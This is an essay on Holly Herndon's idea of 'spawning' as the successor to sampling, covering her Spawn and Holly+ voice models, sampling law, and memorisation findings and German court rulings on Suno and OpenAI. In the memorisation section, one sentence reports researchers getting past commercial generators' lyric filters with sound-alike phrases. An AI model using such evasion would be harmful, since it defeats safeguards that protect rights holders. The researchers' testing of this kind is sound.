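# Holly Herndon's concept of "spawning" as a successor to sampling in music

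## Sampling, and Herndon's first music with a trained voice model

Spawning means making new work with an AI model trained on a particular person's work or likeness. The composer Holly Herndon and her partner, the artist Mat Dryhurst, gave the word this meaning because they thought "sampling", the nearest existing word, described the practice badly. An AI model is a program whose makers adjust its numerical settings using examples, called training data, until it can produce new material that resembles the examples.

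Herndon grew up singing in church choirs in East Tennessee, studied electronic music at Mills College in California and finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2019. Her thesis, *PROTO* (2019), shares its title with the album she released that year and examines how machine learning complicates ideas of authorship and ownership. She works as a pair with Dryhurst, an artist who also builds software. Herndon was using the word "spawning" by September 2020, when she spoke of a "new phase of sampling" in *Version Space* (2020), a conversation with Tabea Nixdorff and Jonathan Zong. Herndon and Dryhurst (2022) formally defined the term in *Infinite Images and the latent camera*, an essay about image generators. They have also applied the idea in Holly+, a model of Herndon's voice that other musicians can use, and in a company called Spawning. The idea grew out of music they made between 2017 and 2019.

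### How sampling works, and whose permission it needs

Sampling means copying part of an existing recording into a new one. A producer picks a passage, such as two bars of drums or a single sung phrase, and copies it, today as part of a digital audio file. She then alters it, perhaps by looping it, slowing it down, raising its pitch, or cutting it up and rearranging the pieces, and combines the result with new parts. However much she alters it, the sound in the new track is still copied from a recording of a sound somebody made in front of a microphone.

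The person being sampled is easily overlooked. Herndon's example is "Return to Innocence", a worldwide hit by the German pop group Enigma that samples an indigenous Taiwanese drinking song. As she told the story to Nixdorff and Zong, someone recorded a Taiwanese couple, the Duanas, performing in Paris. Enigma assumed the recording was archival folk material that was free to use, and eventually settled with the couple out of court.

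In the United States, a record usually carries two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody, harmony and words) and tends to belong to the songwriter or a publisher. The other covers the sound recording, meaning a particular recorded performance, and tends to belong to a record company. A sample copies from both, so the producer usually needs two licences. Either owner can refuse, and no law sets the price. A musician who re-records the passage instead of copying it, a practice called interpolation, needs permission only for the composition.

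The music industry's approach to sampling owes a good deal to *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991). The rapper Biz Markie had sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)"; his side had asked for permission, then released the record without getting it. A federal judge in New York opened his opinion with the commandment against stealing, ordered a halt to sales and referred the matter to prosecutors. His legal reasoning was thin, and he hardly considered how much Biz Markie had taken, but record companies took the ruling as a warning and began clearing samples before release.

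Until *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), it was unclear how small a sample had to be to need no permission. The rap group N.W.A had taken about two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, lowered the pitch and looped it. A trial judge ruled that this was too small to count as infringement. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court whose territory includes Nashville, reversed and held that sampling any amount of a sound recording requires a license: "Get a license or do not sample." The judges added that the rule was easy to live with because artists were free to imitate the sound in a studio.

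In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, declined to follow that ruling. The case concerned a 0.23-second horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue", which the plaintiff said Madonna's producer had copied from an older disco record. The court found that an average listener would not recognise the source, and that such trivial copying does not infringe a recording, just as it does not infringe a composition. Because the two rulings conflict and records are sold in both territories, a cautious label still gets permission for even a tiny sample.

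The judges agreed about imitation. Under the US statute, the copyright in a recording covers the copying of its actual sounds, and anyone may make new sounds that resemble them, however closely. Congress wrote that rule in the 1970s, when imitating a record meant hiring musicians.

### How a model learns from sound

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for work with speech, a three-minute song comes to 2.88 million of them. (Engineers call each measurement a "sample" too, which has nothing to do with sampling records.)

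A model can learn from such a list by predicting it. SampleRNN, a program that Herndon's team used, takes a run of measurements and gives a probability to every value that the next one might have. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the real next value in the recording and nudges the model's settings so that the real value would have scored a little higher. Then it moves along and does the same again, millions of times over. In symbols, the model treats a recording x₁, x₂, …, xₙ as a chain of guesses:

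P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the probability of one measurement given all the earlier ones, and training increases the product of these terms for the recordings in the training data.

To make sound, the program generates values one at a time, with no recording to check against. It starts from silence, draws a value according to its probabilities, adds that value to the list, and uses the longer list to draw the next. This produces a new series of numbers without pasting in passages from the original recordings, which need not be on the machine. The settings carry over regularities from those recordings, such as how one singer's consonants open into vowels. Models sometimes reproduce stretches of their training data closely, which is known as memorisation, so the sound is usually new but not guaranteed to be.

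In an account that REDEF reposted from New York magazine, Herndon said that SampleRNN, trained on her voice, kept getting stuck on vowels. People stretch their vowels when they speak, so in the middle of one the most likely next sound is more of the same vowel, and the program would keep producing it.

Prediction alone produces a kind of babble in somebody's voice. Making the voice perform something specific takes a second input. Zhou, Horgan and colleagues (2018), in *Voice Conversion with Conditional SampleRNN*, trained a model on many speakers, giving it the linguistic content, pitch contour and speaker's identity alongside the audio. The model could then render the content of one person's speech in another person's voice. Herndon's team may not have used this method, but it shows how one recording can determine what happens in a piece while another determines how it sounds.

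### Spawn and the people who trained it

Herndon's album *PROTO* used a neural network called Spawn, which ran on a gaming PC. In The FADER's *How Holly Herndon and her AI baby spawned a new kind of folk music* (2019), Herndon explained that she and Dryhurst bought the parts and built the machine in their studio, the developer and artist Jules LaPlace installed the software, and the team then made its own training sets. They called Spawn their "AI baby" and LaPlace its godfather. Herndon did not think the program was conscious. She told Nixdorff and Zong that the metaphor was meant to show a wide audience how much human labour had gone into Spawn.

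For about the first six months, the team got dull results. They began by converting sounds into spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, so that software used mostly for images could process them. The results were all lo-fi and sounded much the same. SampleRNN was somewhat better. A third method, which built a model of Herndon's voice from hours of her speaking and singing, produced the first words. For this she recorded random phrases in a comfortable range, such as "Alfalfa is healthy for you." The team would get a message that Spawn had produced a new track, listen to it, and mostly be unimpressed. The first take that excited Herndon became the spoken part of the song "Birth."

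Most musical AI of the time worked with notes. A program trained on Bach would produce a score, which a digital instrument would play back cleanly. Spawn worked with recorded sound, which left its output audibly rough. Herndon wanted listeners to hear that roughness because she thought glossy demonstrations made the technology look more advanced than it was and hid the people behind it.

Herndon chose whose sound to use partly by taste and partly on principle. She complained that AI music research drew on Western music from about 1850 to 1950, and she wanted something that reflected her own circle in Berlin. She also says in New Suns' *A Q&A with Holly Herndon* that she built the album on a premise of "consenting data", her own and that of people close to her. The training data included recordings of her voice, Dryhurst's, and a vocal ensemble she put together from friends.

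Strangers also helped train Spawn. Herndon and Dryhurst first showed it in Berlin in April 2018, according to KSUT, at an installation where it responded to visitors' sounds. NVIDIA's *Holly Herndon* describes a later event at the Martin Gropius Bau, a Berlin exhibition hall, where performers led the audience through sung and spoken exercises to train the network. Herndon called these events training ceremonies. The album's publicity, as quoted in Futurism's *AI Baby's First Album*, mentions "hundreds of people" taking part, while Herndon mentions thousands of voices in the later New Suns interview. The tour presumably accounts for part of the increase. At each concert, a singer from the ensemble would sing a line, the audience would sing it back, and the team would record them, hoping to build a voice model of every crowd.

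Someone who sings when invited at a ceremony for training an AI has agreed to something fairly definite, more so than someone who sings along at a concert. Herndon meant the exercise partly as a lesson in how easily anything recorded becomes training data. Spawn accounts for only about a fifth of the album's audio, by her estimate, and much of the rest is people singing together in a room.

### "Godmother"

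The public first heard Spawn on a record in December 2018, with "Godmother", a piece Herndon made with Jlin, an electronic producer from Indiana. The FADER (2018) called it a "percussive, hissy drone piece". In a statement published by her label, 4AD, Herndon said that Spawn generated the music from silence, "with no samples, edits, or overdubs", by listening to Jlin's work and trying to reimagine it in Herndon's voice.

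Accounts differ on what Spawn received. Crack Magazine's *Common ground* (2019) describes Jlin's music as one of the datasets behind the track, and Szumer (2019) likewise reports that the team fed in many of her pieces so that the program could recreate her style. Stereogum's *Inhuman After All* instead says that Herndon and Jlin gave Spawn the stems, or separate layers, of one track they had made together. Jlin's music was training data in the first two accounts, whereas in Stereogum's, Spawn had learned Herndon's voice and the stems determined what it performed.

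Herndon's technical description fits the second account better. She explained that when the program was given a snare drum, it matched it to the closest sound in its model of her voice, which was her saying "T". This is why "Godmother" sounds like beatboxing, although she had never trained Spawn on any. She tried to sing the piece herself and found it too fast. Both accounts may be partly true, and either is compatible with "no samples" if none of Jlin's own audio stayed in the mix. SPIN's *The Artists Using Artificial Intelligence to Dream Up the Future of Music* (2019) describes the results as grafted onto the stems, which would be hard to reconcile with "no samples" if any of the stems remained audible.

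If Jlin had been a stranger and Herndon had tried to clear the track as a sample, she would not have needed a licence for the recording, since no passage of it is in the finished piece. A licence for the composition is more likely to have applied. If Spawn followed Jlin's pattern hit by hit, the result resembles an interpolation played by a program, and Jlin's publisher might have a claim, though US law gives a bare rhythm little protection.

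Neither licence would have covered the use of Jlin's music as material for a model to learn from or respond to. Neither would have covered her style, which copyright does not protect, or the voice that listeners hear on the track. A sampling licence also applies to a specified passage in a specified track, whereas the model that performed "Godmother" remained available to perform other tracks.

Nobody had to argue about this in 2018, because Jlin was a willing collaborator and the voice was Herndon's own. But Herndon wrote in her statement that anyone working with a program like Spawn might come to mimic another person's work or speak through another person's voice, and she asked whether music was heading toward "permission-less mimicry". She thought sampling had raised similar worries about using other people's material, and that AI "accelerates and abstracts" them.

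### Herndon's own history with samples

In a 2019 interview with the Guardian, Herndon compared AI to a sample that could "sprout legs and run". That is a fair description of what happened with "Godmother". A sampled snare is still the same snare after it has been stretched, but a voice model given a snare produces something the voice's owner never sang.

The comparison also suggests some familiarity with samples, though Herndon has since played that down. "I was never one to sample", she says in Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*. She explains that she always made her own sound palettes, so making her own training data felt natural. Her lecture in Tokyo five years before *PROTO*, Red Bull Music Academy's *Holly Herndon* (2014), contradicts this. In it she describes software by Dryhurst that recorded whatever her computer played as she browsed, so that she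 could cut up the recordings and smash them together. Dryhurst called the result "net-concrète", after musique concrète, which Pierre Schaeffer began making from recorded sounds in 1940s France. Her single "Chorus" used the technique, with "audio samples from all over the place". She also sampled a robot for an art installation and began the song "Home" from the sound of a ball dropping.

Taken literally, the later statement is wrong. She may have meant that she did not build tracks from other people's records, and in the same answer she likens her datasets to "making my own samples". "Chorus" fits even that reading poorly, because a recording of someone's browsing picks up whatever other people have put online.

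By the time of *PROTO* she was sampling under stricter terms. For the song "Frontier" she wanted the sound of Sacred Harp, a loud communal style of hymn singing from the American South. As Herndon and colleagues discuss, she wrote a new piece in the style, paid singers to record it, and sampled that instead of an old recording. She did this partly for ethical reasons, because she had come to see the free remixing of archives as a twentieth-century entitlement. It also gave her more musical control. A chord on an old record has fixed intervals, which limit how far a producer can shift its pitch, but with her own material she could write the harmony she needed.

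## Is spawning a new practice or another form of sampling?

Herndon and Dryhurst published their fullest definition of spawning on 5 May 2022, in an essay mostly about how they had used OpenAI's early image generators to extend paintings sideways and build wall-sized scenes patch by patch. Near the end, they turn to DALL·E 2, then a new program for making images from written descriptions, and propose the term "spawning" for what they had been doing with it. They call spawning "a 21st century corollary to the 20th century process of sampling". Sampling let artists collage other people's work into something new, while spawning lets them make "entirely new artworks in the style of other people", using AI systems trained on those people's work or likeness.

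Their first example was Herndon herself. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on captioned pictures from the web, measures how well a phrase fits an image. Enough pictures of Herndon were online for CLIP to link her name with a ginger braid, blue eyes and a laptop. The couple used that link to make cartoon clones of her, personalised memes and a building that looks like her. Herndon later told New Suns that her digital twin in CLIP looks like a promotional photo, because most pictures of her online are promotional. So the essay's first example of spawning involved no music and used a likeness Herndon had not supplied.

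In 2020 Herndon spoke of a new phase of sampling. After she demonstrated a voice model at the Sónar festival in Barcelona, HOLO's *Holly Herndon Demoes AI Voice Transfer* (2021) quoted her on Twitter calling spawning "21st century sampling, with big implications". Over time she and Dryhurst distinguished the two practices more sharply. When their company launched in 2022, Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists* reported that they considered spawning and sampling entirely different things, and Herndon later listed sampling among the "imperfect analogies" for her work. She told Input that people needed a separate account of spawning so that old arguments about sampling would not "derail a productive discussion" of how to handle it fairly. She and Dryhurst were partly trying to steer a debate, which is a good reason to test their distinction.

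### The case for a new practice

Herndon's main argument is that a sample reproduces part of a recording one for one, whereas a model learns what she calls "stylistic features" and produces new sounds that share them. A producer with a model of a singer can use it to make an unlimited number of new songs.

*The infinite as paradigm* (Krysztoforska and Kenny, 2024) starts from the 2022 essay and treats this lack of a limit as the important change. Critics of AI art mostly ask whether a given work is creative or original enough to count as art. Krysztoforska and Kenny think these questions are still useful, but that a model with endless output also calls for looking at culture on a larger scale than individual artists and works.

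Herndon also contrasted models with earlier media in July 2021, when she discussed Holly+ with Darville in *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning*, a day after releasing it. She said film and samples had long allowed people to "re-animate our dead", but only by replaying what they had done. A model, she said, can "have the person do something that they never did", including things they might not have approved of.

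Dryhurst told Input that spawning is "a more reproductive process". He seems to mean biological reproduction, which produces offspring rather than copies, and that would suit the word "spawning". The phrase is awkward in discussions of copyright, where reproduction means copying.

Their statements differ on what a model passes on. The 2021 tweet is about likeness and a model of a voice, and the 2022 essay adds style. The later New Suns definition, "generating new music based on training data", would cover every song a commercial generator makes, including songs that resemble nobody's work. The argument about the person is strongest for voices. Someone who hears a convincing model of Herndon's voice may believe that she sang the words, but a new song in the style of a 1970s disco producer doesn't attribute words to anyone, and musicians have long borrowed each other's styles.

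Some evidence suggests that models pick up features specific to individual artists. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the song generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, with any mention of the artist's own name disguised. They then trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from activity inside the part of the generator that processes lyrics. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing and 8.5% for a classifier that looked only at which words the lyrics used. The trace was weaker in the finished audio, where a classifier identified the right artist for 11% of the generated songs, compared with 45% of the original recordings. Because that classifier was trained on the generated songs themselves, its result shows only that songs made from one artist's lyrics have something audible in common, not that they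 sound like the artist.

### What US copyright leaves open

The US rule that anyone may imitate the sounds of a recording gives the distinction much of its practical force. It comes from section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, under which the owner of a recording controls new works made by rearranging, remixing or otherwise altering its "actual sounds". That is close to a description of sampling. The owner's rights do not extend to a recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". (A fixation is a recording of something.)

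A producer who wants a famous singer's voice on a track needs the record company's permission to sample a phrase from a record. If she instead trains a model on the singer's records and generates a new phrase, then on a plain reading of 114(b) she has made other sounds that imitate the old ones, and the company's copyright in the recording does not cover them. The company might object that the output of a model trained on its recordings is hardly "independent". She could answer that "independent" refers to how the new sounds were made, and that she generated them instead of copying them from a record.

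Section 114(b) applies only to recordings, so a generated track that repeats a protected melody can still infringe the composition. It also does not excuse copying to train a model. But it leaves the singer with little help from copyright, since, as Herndon says, "you cannot copyright a voice". Surface quoted her as saying that the law restricts AI less than it restricts sampling, and that she expected things to get "really ugly really soon".

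Some musicians already use generative tools to get around the legal problems of sampling. Noel-Hirst, Saitis and Bryan-Kinns (2025) interviewed two of them for *Sampling the Latent Space*. For both, generating a sound served the same purpose as disguising a sample, and one talked of reworking material "until it legally becomes a separate entity".

People who doubt that spawning is new may be thinking of what the musician does, the copying that training requires, or what the output contains. Spawning could be new in one of these respects but not in another.

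### What the musician does

The case that spawning continues sampling is stronger than Herndon allows. She says that a sample can only replay what somebody did, but software built on samples has produced new performances for two decades. The early versions of Vocaloid, a singing program that Yamaha introduced in 2004, join short recorded pieces of a real singer's voice. The user can enter words and a melody as often as they like, and each time the program produces a performance that the singer never gave. If producing unlimited new performances were enough to make a practice spawning, Vocaloid would qualify, even though it works by playing back samples.

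Early Vocaloid could not learn a voice from existing records, so its makers needed a singer to come to a studio and record a script covering the sounds of a language. An AI model can learn from songs the singer has already released, which lets its makers use the voices of people who never agreed to take part. Herndon's own recording sessions for *PROTO*, which used scripted phrases, were closer to the Vocaloid arrangement.

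Noel-Hirst and colleagues studied people who sample to learn what designers of AI tools could take from the practice. They assumed that generative AI uses data much as sampling uses samples, so their study cannot prove the resemblance. Over twelve months, Noel-Hirst took part in ten events in London. Six were sessions of CreateDefineRelease, where 60 to 80 people in a club heard producers talk about their methods and listened to each other's tracks. The other four were meetings of ClubWIP, where 25 to 30 people shared pieces under a minute long that followed set rules. Noel-Hirst also interviewed seven musicians for one to two hours each, and the team sorted the material into themes.

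The musicians described sampling as a way of paying attention to their surroundings, playing with what is real, belonging to a community, and giving up or keeping control. One called a sample "a picture of sound" and recorded protests and, whenever they were home, the mountains. Two said this connection weakens as samples get shorter. One of them drew a diagram in which a passage of more than two seconds had the most cultural meaning and a grain of under half a second was mostly raw material.

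At one ClubWIP meeting, a participant used an AI tool to recreate a recording of singing by another participant's relative. The audience liked the piece but disagreed about it after learning that AI was involved. Some thought it was innovative. Others called it cheating, and one said it was "no longer a sample anymore".

That remark answers the claim of continuity well, and it came from someone at an event for people who sample. A sample comes from an occasion when somebody sang and somebody recorded it, but a generated voice can be just as convincing without one. Noel-Hirst and colleagues also cite the philosopher David Gunkel, who argues that remixing prepared people for generative AI but is not equivalent to it. Still, one divided audience is weak evidence, and the two interviewees who used AI to avoid legal trouble evidently saw less of a break from sampling.

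Spawning also changes when musicians make their choices. Someone who samples picks a passage and alters it, while much of the picking for a model happens earlier, when somebody decides what goes into the training data. Dryhurst told Estorick that he and Herndon think about how to make a model that is itself an artwork, and described the curated inputs and trial and error that go into such a system. Herndon, who had been used to controlling every second of sound she released, said that hearing other people perform through her voice was an "aha" moment.

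A person who types a request into a commercial generator hasn't chosen a passage to sample or a dataset to train on. *I made this (sort of)* (2025), a musician's account of working with the song generators Suno and Udio, describes looking for ways of "reinserting" the musician's own voice into the generators' polished output. Herndon and Dryhurst's claim that spawning is a new practice is most convincing when applied to people who build models, or who perform through a model of someone they know.

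### What training copies

Training involves copying, regardless of what the musician does afterwards. Suno is the best-documented case in music, because Munich Regional Court I (2026) described how the company trained two versions of its generator. According to the judgment, Suno used millions of complete recordings, since excerpts are too short to convey how a song develops over several minutes. It took the disputed songs from YouTube by bypassing a barrier against downloading, and it kept backups. This kind of training cuts sound into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and turns each slice into a token, a code for properties such as loudness and timbre, and the finished model contains no audio files.

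Those slices are far shorter than the half-second grain that the London musician regarded as raw material. But the company copied whole songs before slicing them, while a producer who samples usually copies a few seconds, so training involves much more copying than sampling does.

Herndon and Dryhurst can accept this. Their definition of spawning describes how new work is made, and even a model trained only on volunteers requires copying, though with permission. The copying is also why they want consent before training starts. But it does rule out the more flattering view that a model learns by listening, without anyone duplicating anything.

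### What comes out of the model

Memorisation is harder to reconcile with their account, because it reproduces old music in the output. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers of music models measure it. The song generator YuE is an exception. Its developers gave it 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics, then compared 1,200 of its outputs with training songs. *YuE* (2025) reports that even the closest matches were less alike than cover versions of the same song. Later, as Vohra and colleagues recount, other researchers got YuE to reproduce songs by giving it their exact lyrics. A reassuring result across many songs can therefore miss the few that a model reproduces. The same researchers also got past the filters on commercial generators with words that sound similar, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti".

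In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked MixAudio more closely. MixAudio is a generator from the Korean company Neutune, where most of them work. It produces separate instrumental stems, one or several at once. A second or two of recorded sound guides each stem, sometimes along with accompanying music. The team generated 994 stems and searched the training catalogue for similar recordings using four matching programs, which flagged 171 stems. Three of the researchers listened to all 171 and judged that 32 reproduced a recording in the catalogue.

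In 31 of the 32 cases, the match was a duplicate of the recording that had supplied the cue, so nobody could tell whether MixAudio had followed the cue or reproduced something from training. The remaining stem reproduced a recording that the team had not supplied. That recording came back all eight times they repeated the request, but never when they removed the accompanying music. Exact lyrics seem to have worked similarly on YuE, as a cue specific enough to bring out one particular song.

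One clear case in 994 is a low rate, but Kim and colleagues call their counts lower bounds. They examined only stems that a program had flagged and left out bass, drums and vocals. CLAP, a widely used matching program, found only one of the 32 copies, so developers who rely on such tools may underreport memorisation.

German judges have meanwhile ruled that memorisation is copying. In the first case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German authors, which ChatGPT had returned largely word for word in answer to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found for GEMA on copyright. It held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by delivering them to users (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim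 against OpenAI*, 2025). German law lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis), but the judges held that this covers preparing the training data, not the training itself. OpenAI has appealed, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending.

That case was about words, but on 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno in a dispute over the melody, harmony and rhythm of six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". King (2026), in *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*, notes that the lyrics were not at issue. GEMA's side had prompted Suno with each song's title, its original lyrics and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", and Suno had produced songs with recognisable parts of the originals.

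Suno replied that its model holds only learned patterns and that GEMA had deliberately narrowed the prompts to get a match. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the judges rejected both points. The prompts gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and the matches were too long and complex to be chance. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3, which also discards information but still contains the song. An English court had taken the opposite view of an image generator in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. The Suno judgment is not final, and the company was considering an appeal on the day of the ruling.

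Suno has a point about the prompts. GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", though only four times for "Mambo No. 5", and chose the clearest results for the court. The case therefore doesn't show how often Suno copies in ordinary use. All six songs were also well known, and such songs probably appear many times in a large dataset, which makes memorisation more likely. But the number of attempts has little bearing on whether the tunes were in the model, because nobody had entered a melody and Suno still produced a long, recognisable one.

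The ruling supports the claim that models copy, but the copying GEMA complained of resembles an unlicensed cover version rather than sampling. Suno's model had generated the tunes anew, and a band that recorded them without permission would have infringed the same kind of right. The one clear case at Neutune is closer to a sample, since the stem matched the old recording in timbre as well as notes.

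The best defence of Herndon and Dryhurst's distinction is that memorisation is a fault in a process that usually makes something new. Some models memorise more than others, and theirs may be at greater risk than most. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* reports that memorisation in one common type of audio model increases as the training set shrinks, and a model of one person is usually trained on little data. The risk is smaller when a model only converts one voice into another, because the user then supplies the words and notes.

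## Who is credited and paid when others use an artist's voice model

Holly+, which Herndon released on 14 July 2021, is a voice converter of this kind. Visitors to its website upload a recording and, a few minutes later, get back a version in a processed likeness of Herndon's voice. The program keeps the pitches and rhythms of the upload and adds textures and timbres learned from hours of her isolated vocals, as Cotton and Tatar (2023) explain in *Caring Trouble and Musical AI*. Herndon and Dryhurst made it with Chris Deaner and Yotam Mann of Never Before Heard Sounds, a New York company. Herndon told Darville that most earlier tools could handle only one melodic line at a time, but Holly+ accepted a full track. VICE's *Holly Herndon Deepfaked Herself Into a ‘Digital Twin’ That Sings Any Song* reported 1,000 conversions within an hour of the launch.

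The results were scratchy, and nobody was likely to mistake them for Herndon. She told Darville that this made it easier to let anyone use the tool freely, and that a more natural likeness would raise new questions about rights.

More natural versions soon followed. Herndon recorded scripted phrases for one, as she had for *PROTO*, and the resulting model could sing from a score in Catalan, Spanish or German. Another, built with Voctro Labs in Barcelona, converted a singer's voice into hers as they sang. At the TED conference in April 2022, a musician called Pher sang into one microphone in his own voice and into a second in Herndon's, while she stood silently beside him. NPR later broadcast extracts. When Dryhurst first tried the live version, Herndon heard her own voice with a hint of his British accent. She said in Document Journal's *Who does your voice belong to?* (2022) that she had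 to leave the room.

The accent shows how much the person at the microphone still contributes. Herndon uses the term "identity play" for performing or making work as another person, with that person's permission. She told New Suns that the phrase is a pun on IP, or intellectual property. Her example is an hour-long show in Helsinki in which Sam Fuller-Smith gave a partly autobiographical performance as Herndon, accompanied by a choir.

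### Two rules about money

In 2021 Holly+ had different rules for ordinary use and official works. Herndon told Darville that she and Dryhurst had considered requiring permission to release tracks on Spotify but decided against it. She compared Holly+ to a free software instrument and said that whatever people made with it was "100% yours". Under the rules in Holly+ DAO's *Welcome to the Holly+ Zora Auction House!*, even someone who submitted a piece for official approval could put it on an album or a streaming service, and crediting Holly+ was optional.

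A work was official if the Holly+ DAO had approved it. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that votes and handles money through rules recorded on a blockchain. The group turned approved works into NFTs, which are blockchain entries recording who owns an item, and auctioned them on the platform Zora. The artist received 50% of the profit, the DAO's treasury 40% and Herndon 10%. On resales, the three shared a 10% royalty in the same proportions.

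Suppose an approved track made a profit of $1,000 at auction. The artist would get $500, the treasury $400 and Herndon $100. If the buyer later resold it for $3,000, the artist would get $150 of the $300 royalty, the treasury $120 and Herndon $30. If the artist instead skipped the auction and put the track on Spotify, Herndon would earn nothing, however popular it became.

At the launch, VICE reported stricter terms, under which people could freely release what they made but needed permission to use it commercially. VICE may have applied the rule for official works to everything. Herndon's interview and the auction rules are better evidence of what users could do. Dryhurst also told Yalcinkaya (2021), in *Holly Herndon on vocal deep fakes and launching her digital twin Holly+*, that people could use the voice "for whatever they like".

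Dryhurst described the arrangement differently in a conversation with the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist, published in October 2024, saying that the project would share profits from any media made with Herndon's voice "50-50 back to Holly". This fits the auction split only if "Holly" means the whole project, since four-fifths of that half went to the treasury. It doesn't fit the 2021 rule for ordinary releases. Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, also report a split of about 50% on royalties for tracks made with the voices of Herndon, Grimes and Sevdaliza. That matches Grimes's 2023 offer, in which she invited people to release songs in her voice and share the royalties equally. Herndon may have set new terms for her more realistic models, but neither Dryhurst nor Pons and colleagues mention a change.

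Artists had sold 70 Holly+ works by 2022, according to STARTS Prize's *Holly+*, the entry for a European award that the project won that year. The entry lists no prices, and Herndon and Dryhurst do not seem to have published payouts or voting records. Someone with enough time could probably recover the prices from the blockchain. Without them, it's hard to tell whether the treasury paid for much of the new software it was meant to fund.

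### Who votes, and on what

Members vote with tokens called VOICE. Herndon gave these to collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists she had selected. There was no public sale. The first members were Herndon, Dryhurst, their management, Deaner and Mann. By 2022 hundreds of people could vote, and Herndon later said she had never met many of them. Members judged pieces by whether they would "contribute to the value of the voice", a phrase Resident Advisor quoted from her launch post. Herndon can overrule the members on any use of her voice, though she told New Suns that she may never do so.

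The DAO's approval certifies that a recording is authorized. If a recording of Herndon's voice contains something vile, anyone can check whether the DAO approved it and, if not, treat it as a bootleg. This protects her only among people who check, and it doesn't stop the recording from spreading.

Cotton and Tatar doubt that the DAO decentralised very much. By the time members could vote, Herndon and Never Before Heard Sounds had already decided how the model worked and set the terms of use, which left members to judge finished pieces. Membership favoured people with money, connections or talent that Herndon recognised, and Cotton and Tatar could not find out who the members were. They also worry that members who share in profits might approve whatever sells. The auction rules weaken this last objection because they put the 40% into a treasury for new tools, although VICE and Resident Advisor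 had reported that it would go to the members.

Membership in the DAO was deliberately selective. Herndon told VICE that voters needed to "understand who I am and what I represent", and a public token sale would have let a hostile stranger buy influence over her voice. She also wants the DAO to look after the voice when she is dead, because she trusts such a group more than an heir who doesn't know her work. A century from now, there will be no veto and no member will remember her, and Cotton and Tatar ask how members could then judge what she would have wanted.

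### Why share a voice at all?

Herndon thinks it makes sense for a community to share control of her voice, mainly because she sees a voice as already partly communal. People learn to speak by copying those around them, and singers pick up styles from other singers.

This is a good argument against treating a voice as one person's invention. It is a weaker justification for the DAO, because most of its members are not people Herndon learned from. By that reasoning, the church choirs of East Tennessee have a better claim than someone who bought one of her NFTs.

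Herndon's practical reasons for letting others use her voice are stronger. She told Darville that policing every imitation would take a team of lawyers, which most musicians don't have. She also expected free use to make her own work more valuable, borrowing a theory that the more widely people see or hear an artwork, the more the certified original is worth.

That theory suits an artist who already has an audience. A thousand Holly+ tracks advertise Herndon, who can sell concert tickets, exhibitions and official works. An unknown session singer has no certified originals to sell, and a free model of her voice would compete with her for work. The few artists who have followed Herndon's example also had audiences. Pons and colleagues collected 337 works made with AI and found only three public voice models, by Herndon, Grimes and Sevdaliza. Their survey left out casual users and commercial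 platforms, so there may be others, but it lists no unknown singer who gained from giving a voice away.

After Herndon's TED talk, singers told her they worried about losing control of their voices. Herndon answered that each person should own their voice model and decide whether to publish it, license it or keep it private. When NPR's interviewer suggested that Beyoncé might object to fans selling songs in her voice, Herndon said Beyoncé, not her label, should decide. The FADER's *Holly Herndon and The Little Mermaid explain why it's too early* (2023) reported that in May 2023 she used a clip from *The Little Mermaid*, whose heroine trades away her voice, to warn artists against signing their vocal rights over to AI companies.

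### Fifteen choirs and a singing public

Holly+ required consulting only one singer, but *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at London's Serpentine gallery in October 2024, required agreement from 15 choirs. Herndon and Dryhurst wrote a songbook of hymns and vocal exercises for training a model, then travelled around the UK to record it, as described in Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*. The choirs included the Blackburn People's Choir, the Carnoustie Choir and HIVE Choir in Belfast. Researchers at the French institute IRCAM and engineers at Stability AI helped train the models, according to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024), a study of how the choristers wanted to govern their recordings.

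Serpentine called the scheme a data trust experiment, in which a company acts as an intermediary between the singers and anyone who wants the recordings. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *UK Choral AI Dataset* names SG Commerce Limited as the intermediary, lists a data steward, and calls the choir members the "Data Community". Serpentine (2025) published a licence for the recordings that covers their use in training AI models, and a public catalogue of software licences classes the licence as non-commercial.

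Obrist asked Herndon how the choirs would co-own the work. She answered that they would govern the terms on which others use the dataset. That right is narrower than co-ownership and doesn't settle who owns the models trained for the exhibition. A non-commercial licence also brings in little or no money to share. Herndon hopes that groups will eventually earn from such datasets. She plans to train a general model on public-domain material and then adapt it using recordings whose owners get paid.

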